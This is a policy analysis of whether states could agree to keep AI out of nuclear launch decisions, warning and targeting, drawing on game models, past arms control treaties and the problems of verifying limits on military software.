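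Analysts have long doubted that states simply react to one another's weapons. War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies, including one by Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe at the RAND Corporation in the late 1960s, prompted by concern that this assumption had badly misled American policy. *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (Kroenig, 2022) raises the same question about today's United States, Russia and China. Russia has been modernising its long-range nuclear forces since the mid-2000s, well before the current excitement about AI.

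Governments may also misjudge the accident cost, and the threshold depends on their estimate of it. Suppose the true cost is 2, so a state should never automate, but its leaders think it is 0.5. They will automate whenever they are less than 50% sure of their rival's restraint. Experience would correct this mistake only slowly. A system with a 1% chance of a mistaken launch each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and its operators could easily take those ten years as proof that it is safe.

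The outlook is more encouraging when we count only relevant rivals, because hardly any state needs to worry about all eight other nuclear-armed states. Britain and France are American allies, and Jervis notes that after Hitler's rise each felt safer when the other added weapons. Pakistan plans mainly against India. The United States has to consider Russia, China and North Korea. If it were 90% confident in each, it would be 73% confident in all three, which is just enough for restraint. But a rival may have a rival of its own, which makes restraint harder.

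### The United States, China and Russia

China and the United States have already reacted to each other's weapons. In 2002, the United States left a treaty that limited missile defences. Its investment in them then prompted China to develop hypersonic gliders and missiles with several warheads, according to *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024). American surveillance and precision weapons in East Asia have also pushed China to improve its command systems and protect its nuclear forces. The Pentagon is in turn pursuing hypersonic weapons and drone swarms, where Guerra considers China ahead.

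This is fairly good evidence for the targeting game, but weaker evidence that either country would copy the other's automation of nuclear decisions. The two countries' 2024 statement on human control suggests that both see automated launch as more like a Stag Hunt.

Russia complicates any deal between the United States and China. Before the Shenzhen summit, Moscow was wary of a common limit on AI in nuclear command because the limit could restrict what Russia's military could do, according to *Китай, Русия и САЩ обсъждат AI ограничения за ядрените арсенали*, a Bulgarian report from Fakti.bg. If Russia stayed out, the United States could probably still do without automated launch, as it has while Russia kept Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation.

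AI targeting would be much harder to limit if Russia did not join. The United States would want to keep looking for Russian mobile launchers, and software that finds those could probably be adapted to find Chinese ones. China might then conclude that the United States had broken its promise, even if American officials meant to use the software only against Russia. The two countries could try to exempt systems aimed at Russia, but China would have little reason to trust an exemption that depended on where the United States pointed its satellites.

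China and the United States also doubt that limits would affect them equally. American officials worry that broad restrictions could strengthen China's position, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. The two countries agreed on an AI dialogue and incident channel in September 2026, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these include no enforcement or verification. Talks could still help with automated launch, where each country mainly needs reassurance about the other. They help much less with AI targeting, because a state still gains from adopting it even when reassured about its rival.

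### China, India and Pakistan

In South Asia the rivalries form a chain. Pakistan worries mainly about India, India about both Pakistan and China, and China mostly about the United States. If the United States got better at tracking Chinese missiles, China could expand or speed up its forces, India could respond to China, and Pakistan could respond to India, even though no American weapon had directly changed Pakistan's position.

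Some of these links are visible in the region's weapons. Su and colleagues report that Pakistan has worked on missiles with several warheads partly in response to Indian missile defences that incorporate AI. India has reportedly negotiated to buy long-range warning radars from Russia. It also keeps some missiles in sealed canisters, which can store them with their warheads attached. Some analysts see this as preparation for launch on warning. But neither the radars nor the canisters have a known connection to AI, so there is still little evidence for a chain of AI adoption.

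The short distances make Pakistan's position especially difficult. In 2025, India struck the air base near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters with BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition, according to Su and colleagues. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster.

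Software might classify the missile in that time, but no leader could hear the result, question it and make a sensible decision. Faster warning would therefore lead either to an automated response or to no response until after impact. Waiting is the safer choice if Pakistan's weapons can survive the first strike. If its leaders doubt that the weapons would survive, being the only side to hold back looks closer to the payoff of 0 in the launch game.

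A ban between India and Pakistan would include Pakistan's main rival but leave out China, one of India's. India would probably want China to join, and China would want the United States to join. Each government can reasonably ask that its rival be bound first, so a regional agreement could fail even if all its proposed members preferred restraint. This problem is smaller for automated launch, because neither India nor China clearly needs to automate launch if the other does. China affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in its 2024 statement with the United States, and India's delegate took a similar position at the UN in 2025. Pakistan is not known to have announced such a policy, but Su and colleagues report that it endorsed a 2024 summit document on military AI that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions.

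### Talk of a race

Talking about AI as a race may itself cause states to adopt it. Arbel and Tokson argue that the metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma in which each country invests because it believes it is in a race, and its rivals take the investment as proof that they are in one too. They also expect military leaders to hand too much authority to AI for the sake of speed.

American policy gives this argument some support. According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo to commanders that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI doesn't do what people intend. Under the strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, every combatant command had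 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow the department's lead AI projects. These commands include Strategic Command, which has nuclear forces. The order does not require Strategic Command's projects to involve nuclear decisions, and the American promise of human control still applies.

In the launch game, this kind of talk makes leaders less confident that rivals will show restraint and encourages them to discount accidents. For example, a state that is 50% sure its rival will show restraint would do the same if it put the accident cost at 1, because the threshold for restraint would be 1/3. If its leaders ignored accidents, the threshold would rise to 2/3 and the state would automate.

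Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric could lead developers to neglect safety. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no AI arms race, but that states which believe in one may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. A state could therefore create a danger by reacting to a rival's lead that does not exist.

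In the late 1950s, American experts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pushed for a rapid build-up. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022). AI could be even easier to misjudge. The same article cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who argues that a state can fake AI progress fairly easily and that others may then spend heavily trying to copy something that does not exist.

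Talking about a race can also lead people to overlook the option of restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did. He concluded that Britain should build.

Rhetoric about a race is only part of the explanation. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and AI has already proved useful in conventional wars. A government would gain from using AI to find its enemy's missiles even if it never used the word "race". Calmer language would probably do more to prevent automated launch than to prevent this use of AI, because a state's decision to automate launch depends on what it thinks its rivals will do.

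## What happened to earlier weapons limits that were hard to check or that some states refused?

The games above used invented payoffs, but governments have faced similar choices with real weapons. Most states that joined earlier weapons limits have kept them. The failures came mainly from governments that still wanted the weapon and thought they could break the limit without being punished, or that decided a neighbour had become too dangerous. Each of the four limits in the table had a weakness that a ban on AI in nuclear systems might share.

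| Limit | What it covers | Important states outside | How states check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | Israel | No inspections; members can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons | Israel, Egypt, North Korea | Declarations and international inspectors |
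| Withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons on land and at sea | All other nuclear-armed states | No agreed checks |
| Mine Ban Treaty, in force since 1999 | Making, storing, transferring and using anti-personnel mines | United States, Russia, China, India | Members report on their own stocks |

### Biological weapons: cheating from the start

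The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. A year later it founded Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of its secret weapons programme. At its peak the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people, more than any other in the world, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. About half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, which the convention allows, so even a visitor to a laboratory might not have recognised a violation.

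Other governments needed almost two decades to get the truth about the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States formally reported a violation to Congress in 1984, and a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. When the United States and Britain confronted Moscow in 1990, it sent a written denial. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, delivered it to the foreign ministry and later recalled a deputy minister saying he knew none of it was true. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in April 1992.

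Moscow risked little by cheating because it had a veto in the Security Council, where members could take complaints. Alibek also wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the United States had ended its own programme, although President Nixon had done so in 1969. A state can therefore fear being the only one to show restraint even when its rival is showing it.

The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme when it suspected the Soviet Union of running one. It had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack and saw little military use for biological weapons. A state can tolerate a rival's cheating if it would gain nothing by copying the rival, which matters a good deal for automated nuclear launch.

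The convention still has the same weakness. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) concludes that Russia and North Korea both have offensive biological weapons programmes. Russia denies having one, and the United States keeps part of its evidence secret. Members have exchanged data every year since 1987, and more than 110 submitted reports for 2024. Russia, however, reports only that it has nothing new to declare. Talks on strengthening the convention ended in procedural deadlock in 2025, according to SIPRI, a Swedish arms research institute.

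### Chemical weapons: inspectors without punishment

The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the biological one, provides for inspections. Members declare their stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check them. This worked well for states that wanted to disarm. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons.

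Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. Bashar al-Assad's government accepted a deal that the United States and Russia had negotiated and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed under the inspectors' supervision.

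Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. International investigators found them responsible for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Syria had either hidden some sarin or made more. It didn't need to hide chlorine, because countries use chlorine to purify water and the convention bans it only as a weapon.

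The inspectors produced good evidence, but they couldn't punish anyone. Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed an extension of the joint UN investigation in November 2017. The United States fired missiles at Syrian bases after two of the attacks. The convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, and Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, attribute Assad's use of gas to a lack of fear of retribution. His victims had no gas of their own. Nazi Germany made the same calculation when it gassed millions of people who could not retaliate but never used gas against armies that could. Inspectors reduced the amount of sarin in Syria, which probably saved lives, but they could not make gas useless to a government fighting its own people.

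### Short-range nuclear weapons: promises nobody checked

The closest precedent for today's pledges on AI is a set of promises that American, Soviet and Russian presidents made in speeches. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on surface ships and attack submarines, and he invited the Soviet Union to do something similar. Mikhail Gorbachev made comparable promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. The promises were political commitments that no treaty made binding, and they included no provision for checking whether either side kept them.

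The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, more than any nuclear treaty had achieved at the time, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 and its dismantling in 2003. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017) reports that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all returned the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia, even though the Soviet Union collapsed within days of their promise to do so.

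Both governments had good reasons of their own to act. American commanders found nuclear artillery expensive and troublesome, and more accurate conventional weapons had largely replaced it. After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, Bush also feared that Soviet warheads could end up in the wrong hands. Critics say both countries would have scrapped these weapons anyway, and a Russian legislator said the same of the Soviet ones in 1999. But the Pentagon's policy staff had strongly opposed giving up nuclear artillery, so the initiative probably at least sped up the cuts.

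Without verification, even the number of weapons remained uncertain. The United States promised to eliminate its stock of one type of missile warhead. Outsiders understood that stock to be 850 warheads, but later documents showed that the United States had dismantled 1,170. Estimates of the Soviet arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, so nobody could say what share of it Russia had destroyed.

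The doubts are strongest about Russia's ground forces. Gorbachev promised to eliminate all nuclear warheads for their artillery, mines and short-range missiles. In 2005 a Russian general told American officials that he could not say whether Russia would carry out all its pledges. By 2020 the US government had concluded that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the promise about ground forces. Russian units with Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, took part in an exercise for short-range nuclear weapons in 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

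Russia may also have moved some short-range warheads abroad again, after saying in 2005 that all of them were on its own territory. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, claimed in December 2024 to be hosting "dozens" of Russian warheads, but by March 2026 there was no conclusive public evidence of any in Belarus. The Bulletin estimates that Russia now has nearly 1,800 short-range warheads. Most of the Soviet arsenal is therefore gone, but Russia has apparently kept its promise less closely where it found a new use for the weapons.

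### Landmines: when the outsider became a threat

By 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty had been in force for about 25 years without Russia and had 166 members, including all three Baltic states, Poland and Finland. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed to leave on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that all five cited the increased military danger from Russia.

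A withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect after six months. The Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, and Finland followed on 10 January 2026 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Poland's six months ended on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they plan to make mines again. Ukraine, another member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this.

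After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its neighbours thought a Russian attack was more likely. Russia's absence from the treaty alone does not explain these exits, because it had always refused to join. The departing states also moved together. The Baltic and Polish defence and foreign policy establishments reached the same conclusion in spring 2025, and Finland's prime minister announced a similar position in April. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that agreements are harder to sustain when one state's defection gives others a reason to defect. However, Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

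Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) criticises the withdrawals for putting civilians at unnecessary risk. Supporters of the treaty also doubt that mines have enough military value to justify the risk. The departing governments evidently disagreed. Any member can leave with six months' notice, so the treaty depends on how its members judge their own security.

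### Scharre and Lamberth's conditions

Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to limit weapons from the medieval crossbow to modern missiles. They count a limit as successful only if states restrain themselves, and they find that legal status makes little difference. They argue that success depends on how much states want a limit and how feasible it is.

Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of setting off a crisis. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are much more horrible than poison gas, but nuclear-armed states kept them while most states with gas gave it up, because nuclear weapons are far more useful for winning or deterring a war.

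A limit is feasible if states know exactly what it forbids, can follow it in practice and can see whether others do. It also helps if only a few states have to agree. Any soldier can understand the rule "no gas". By contrast, early twentieth-century rules allowed submarines but restricted how they could attack merchant ships. A submarine that surfaced to give the merchant crew time to escape became an easy target, and navies abandoned the rules in wartime.

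States don't always need inspectors to limit weapons. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had none, perhaps because governments assumed they could see one another building battleships. According to Scharre and Lamberth, fear that the enemy will respond in kind restrains states in war more than the law does.

This account fits Syria and the landmine treaty well. It fits the 1991–92 withdrawals less neatly, because the two countries removed thousands of weapons even though neither could check the other. The weapons' low military value seems to have made up for the lack of verification. The account is still a useful checklist for AI, but it explains the past better than it predicts the future, because it is hard to measure how much a government values a weapon until it gives the weapon up or refuses to.

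### Two very different bans

The conditions give quite different results for a ban on AI launch authority and a ban on AI in warning or planning.

| Condition | Ban on AI launch authority | Ban on AI in warning or planning |
|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Low for most states | High |
| Harm avoided | An accidental nuclear war | Disputed, since AI could also prevent false alarms |
| Clarity | Fairly clear, except for orders given in advance | Poor |
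| Ease of complying | Easy for states that already keep people in charge | Hard, because the systems are already heavily automated |
| Visibility to rivals | Very low | Very low |
| States that have to agree | Nine | Nine |

A ban on AI launch authority resembles the 1991–92 withdrawals, because most governments would be promising not to do something they don't want to do. It also has something in common with the 1995 ban on lasers intended to blind people permanently. That ban has worked partly because it is narrow and still lets armies use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily. It also defines the weapon by its purpose, which Scharre and Lamberth recommend for new technologies because negotiators are bad at predicting technical details.

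Negotiators could write the launch rule in the same way, by requiring a person to decide on every nuclear launch at the time of launch. The rule would cover a 1980s computer as well as a neural network, so nobody would need to define AI, and the definition was one of Russia's objections to the UN resolution. The rule would also ban launches ordered in advance, although a state that wanted a fail-deadly system would presumably refuse to sign.

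Scharre and Lamberth expect that a state could not check whether an adversary was following limits on AI in nuclear command and control. This is an obvious weakness, but the American response to Soviet biological weapons suggests that such limits may still be workable for states that can retaliate after an attack.

The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty point to a more serious danger, which is that a government could sincerely support a ban on AI in nuclear systems for twenty years, then change its mind when it started to fear a strike on its leaders. The Mine Ban Treaty gave other countries six months' notice of a withdrawal, but a political promise about AI, like those of 1991, would require none.

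A ban on AI in missile warning does badly on almost every condition. Governments would give up real benefits, and it is hard to define what the ban would cover. Scharre and Lamberth compare a general "no AI" rule to a nineteenth-century promise not to use industrial technology in war. States restricted some industrial products, such as poison gas, but could never have agreed to fight without railways and factories.

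A narrower rule might allow AI in warning centres but require officers to confirm every alert with independent evidence. This would be much clearer than "no AI", but it could fail the way the submarine rules did. Officers might follow it in peacetime but skip it when missiles seemed to be fifteen minutes away, which is when it matters most.

The use of AI in planning would be even harder to limit, especially in the search for an enemy's missiles and submarines, because a government gains from it whatever its rivals do. Of the four cases, the Soviet biological programme is probably the best guide to what would happen. States could sign the ban and continue the work while calling it something the ban permits.

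### Most members kept their promises

Defenders of arms control can reasonably object to this focus on failures. The Biological Weapons Convention had 186 members at the end of 2024. The State Department found two of them (about 1%) in violation and had concerns about China and Iran. More than 160 states remain in the Mine Ban Treaty, and one government's use of gas did not lead the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to rebuild their stockpiles. Scharre and Lamberth regard the bans on chemical and biological weapons as among the most successful ever, despite the violations.

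However, the 1% figure makes the convention look more effective than it has been. Most of its members never had biological weapons to give up, while the Soviet Union had the largest programme in the world. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a single serious violator of a ban on AI in nuclear systems would make up 11% of the states that mattered.

Partial compliance with a ban on automated launch could still greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose that each automated system had a 1% chance a year of firing by mistake. If all nine nuclear-armed states had one, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 8.6% a year. If eight kept the ban and one broke it, the chance would fall to 1%. Partial compliance with a ban on AI that hunts for submarines would offer less protection, since a single violator could threaten every other state's forces.

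Norms can also restrain states that never join a treaty. The United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty because it wanted mines for the defence of South Korea, but for more than two decades it behaved almost like a member. Abramson counts one use, in Afghanistan in 2002, and no production of new mines. The United States transferred no mines until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and it was the world's largest funder of mine clearance.

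This restraint was easy to undo. In a memo of 2 December 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the previous administration's limits, allowed mines to be used anywhere in the world and let commanders decide when to lay self-deactivating mines. Russia, the non-member that worried Finland, has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. The norm had restrained the United States, which had little need for mines, but not Russia, whose behaviour mattered most to the treaty's members.

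A norm against AI launch authority might do better because it would build on an existing practice. Scharre and Lamberth observe that successful bans often build on earlier ones, as modern bans on chemical and biological weapons grew out of an ancient disgust at poison. Leaders have personally controlled nuclear weapons since 1945, and five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly said that humans should decide whether to use them. Software that sorts radar data faces no comparable tradition of disapproval.

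### From weapons to software

AI most resembles physical weapons technologies that also have peaceful uses. The State Department says it has trouble telling Iran's permitted medical research from work that the biological convention forbids. Syria could legally own chlorine until it put the chemical in a bomb. Similarly, a program that finds ships in satellite images could help a coastguard or search for missile submarines.

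The comparison with earlier weapons is weaker on secrecy, because AI in a nuclear command system would be easier to hide. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat for years despite its dozens of sites and thousands of employees, but some of its scientists eventually exposed it. A small team could add a model to an existing command system, leaving fewer buildings to photograph and fewer people who might defect. Its use would also be harder to prove. Gas leaves victims and chemical traces that investigators can examine, whereas a misleading recommendation to a leader might leave only a log file on a computer that the state controls.

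Promises about software are also much easier to reverse. Finland needs factories or suppliers before it can lay new mines, and the United States would have needed years to rebuild the nuclear artillery it destroyed. But a government could delete a banned program before an inspection and reinstall it the same evening. Scharre and Lamberth similarly point out that states could update software after inspectors leave, and they call inspections a weak solution unless states can overcome that problem.

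Launch authority is partly an exception, because it doesn't depend on software alone. Replacing crews who turn keys and check codes with a machine would mean rewiring equipment, rewriting procedures and reassigning people who know what their old job was. Those changes would be easier to hide than a weapons factory, but harder to make and reverse than a software update in a warning centre.

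## Can anyone check whether a state keeps such a limit?

Outsiders cannot currently confirm that a government has kept AI out of its nuclear systems, and inspectors would help much less than they do with missiles. Compliance is hardest to check for software that handles warnings, plans or targets, and somewhat easier to check for the launch order, which still depends on people, keys and wiring. A limit can also hold under weak monitoring if a state would gain little by cheating, so the same monitoring might be enough for a ban on automated launch but not for a ban on AI targeting.

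### Silos and source code

Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Earlier treaties mostly covered things visible to satellites, such as missile silos, submarines under construction and test flights. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the United States and the Soviet Union had no inspectors under their first limits on long-range missiles, in the 1970s, and relied on satellites and presumably spies. Satellites can't show what programmers are writing inside a building. Most AI work is also civilian, so even knowing a lot about a country's AI industry would reveal little about its missiles.

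Lin thinks on-site inspections wouldn't solve this, because inspectors can't tell what a computer does unless they read the code running on it, and a determined cheat could fairly easily disguise its purpose. A state would also have to give up uses of AI that might be valuable, in exchange for a promise it couldn't check. Lin concludes that states should not rely on agreements to protect their nuclear forces from a rival's AI.

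Even full access to machine-learning software may not let an inspector verify a limit, because a trained network is mostly a long list of numbers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the physical measurements that arms control has relied on, which trained experts can confirm independently. For example, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile with three warheads from a permitted one with a single warhead, without opening the canister. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained network, has not yet produced a test that AI experts generally accept as conclusive.

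Lin's argument is strongest for AI that finds an enemy's submarines and missiles, the threat he starts from, but it is too sweeping as a claim about every limit on AI in nuclear command. Inspectors could check some facts about the launch order without reading any code, such as whether a missile fires only after two people turn keys. States have also kept promises that nobody could check. The United States and Russia withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons after 1991 without any agreed verification.

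### How much does it help to find nothing?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has secretly broken a ban. Its spies or inspectors detect 30% of breaches and raise false alarms about 5% of states that comply.

In 1,000 such cases, 200 rivals would be cheating and 800 would be honest. The monitor would miss 140 of the cheats and find nothing on 760 of the honest states. Of the 900 cases in which it found nothing, 140 would be breaches, or about 16%. The government already put the chance of a breach at 20%, so it has learned very little. A monitor that detected 90% of breaches would miss only 20 cheats, and the chance of a breach when it found nothing would fall to 20 in 780, or about 3%.

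| Share of breaches the monitor detects | Chance of a breach if it finds nothing | Chance of a breach if it raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 90% | 3% | 82% |

A government that acted on every alarm from the weaker monitor would be wrong 40% of the time, and the accused state would know that.

Repeating a weak check can help. Seven checks that found nothing would bring the 20% down to about 3%, although there would also be a 30% chance of accusing an honest rival at least once. But this works only if the checks are independent, and software hidden well enough to escape the first inspection will probably escape the seventh.

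Whether 30% is good enough depends on what the limit covers. In the launch game described earlier, a state refrains from automating its launch system if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. A state that started out 60% sure would be 67% sure after the weaker monitor found nothing, which is just enough.

In the targeting game, a state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and 2 a year afterwards, while a state that shows restraint gets 3 a year. Let *d* be the chance that the monitor detects the breach each year. With next year's payoff weighted at 0.9 as before, cheating is worth *V* = 4 + 0.9[20*d* + (1 − *d*)*V*], because 2 a year forever is worth 20. Restraint is worth 30, so cheating is no better than restraint if *d* is at least 1/9, or about 11%. If adopting alone yields 6 a year instead of 4, *d* has to be at least 1/3, and the 30% monitor is no longer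 enough.

So weak monitoring can support a limit on something that states don't much want, but it fails once cheating could decide a war. The payoffs and the 30% detection rate are invented. Nobody knows how often spies or inspectors would find forbidden software in a nuclear bunker, and the true rate could be far lower.

### Why a government might refuse inspectors

Inspections can undermine an arms control deal by revealing too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that could secretly arm and a rival that monitors it. The rival has to see enough to notice cheating, but the monitored state has to be sure that the rival won't learn so much that attacking becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. If detecting cheating requires more openness than the monitored state can safely allow, no inspection arrangement will work, and the states arm even though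 both would be better off with a deal.

In the model, the two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is that inspectors might also learn other things about the state.

Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to overthrow it. In 2002 American intelligence agencies still concluded that Iraq was pursuing these weapons. They had almost no direct evidence, but Iraq had hidden things so well before that they didn't expect to find any. In effect, they assumed that monitoring would detect hardly any breaches, so finding nothing couldn't reassure them. According to Coe and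 Vaynman, this contributed to the 2003 war.

Checking compliance is probably hardest when a capability is small, quick to deploy, similar to things the agreement allows, and close to other secrets. AI in nuclear command has all four features. An inspector who studied the warning software might learn which heat signatures it ignores, and one who traced the communication links might learn how to cut them. A government could reasonably fear that an inspection would show an enemy how to strike first.

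The Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons failed for similar reasons. In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a ban that both sides could verify. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, while the Americans worried that the Soviet Union could hide weapons on ordinary satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It also said that inspections could reveal too much about American space technology.

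Limits on military AI are harder to check than limits on nuclear material or warships, because a military AI program can look just like a civilian one, and AI is spreading through so much of the armed forces and the economy that an inspector could learn a great deal about both. A plant that enriches fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, but an inspector there learns little about the country's army or navy, and states have accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear power programmes. Warships were widely used when the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited them, but they looked different from cargo ships, and spies could count them.

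AI could also improve monitoring, for example by searching satellite images for undeclared missiles. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technology like this doesn't always make arms control easier, because the same information can give the monitoring state a military advantage. Software that counts a rival's mobile launchers to verify a treaty could also help a bomber crew find them.

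### What states could show each other

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Several measures would partly do this, but most work better for the launch order than for the software around it.

A declaration is the easiest option. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to all nuclear-armed states or, if a joint statement is too difficult, having leaders make their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, which draws on talks from 2022 to 2024 among experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would also build on joint political declarations.

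A government's declaration doesn't show what its computers do, and its wording can leave the government free to change its policy later. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", according to Su and colleagues. That is reassuring about Russia's plans at the time, but the word "currently" means he didn't promise to keep a human in the decision.

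A more useful declaration would list what AI does in each part of a nuclear system. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. Nobody can tell from this whether the software sorts radar tracks or ranks targets. Other governments could compare the specific claims in a detailed list with their own intelligence.

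International inspections of nuclear material similarly start from declarations. Baker shows that the original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, although other people discovered those programmes or the governments abandoned them before they produced a weapon. Inspectors could miss a forbidden model inside a command bunker in the same way.

Officials from states without nuclear weapons have worried that promising human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that this concern led the United States to leave the promise out of a 2023 declaration on military AI, for which it wanted wide support.

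States could also demonstrate the human steps in a launch. Visiting officers might watch a crew receive a test message, check its code and turn the keys, perhaps on training equipment to reveal less about the real site. They would see that the procedure needs people and that the equipment stops without them, but not whether other sites work the same way, whether the state could bypass the crew in wartime, or whether the crew would be free to refuse. A demonstration of the Soviet Perimeter system, for example, could have confirmed that officers were in the bunker without showing how much choice they had.

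Isolating the launch equipment would give inspectors something more permanent to look at. AI in a warning centre could send its results to a screen that people read, through a one-way data link such as an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The software would have no connection to the launch equipment, and the launch order would go through a separate terminal that only people can operate. Inspectors can examine a cable more easily than a neural network, and if they checked every connection, they could be fairly sure that the AI couldn't launch anything by itself.

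However, a hidden connection elsewhere would defeat the arrangement, and looking for one would mean mapping some of the country's most secret wiring. The link also doesn't protect against bad advice. A leader who reads a false warning can still order a launch through the approved terminal, so isolation enforces a "human in the loop" rule but not meaningful human control.

A sealed log would record each step of a drill or alert, including who approved it and when. The state would keep the record secret but give its rival a short code calculated from it by computer. If the state later changed even one entry, the record would no longer match the code. After a false alarm, the state could reveal the relevant part of the log to show that officers had stopped the process, or that a machine had failed. The rival could use the code to check that nobody had altered the record since the code was made,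 but not that the record was complete or true. The log would be useful mainly for exercises and near misses, because it would be of little use after a nuclear war.

"Firebreaks" is a broader term. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, uses it for any specific policy that prevents the worst harms of AI in nuclear operations. The three organisations plan to test such policies in tabletop exercises for the United States, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. Daryl Kimball uses the word more narrowly in Arms Control Today, proposing technical talks on automated barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such a barrier might let a program recommend a higher alert level but not order one.

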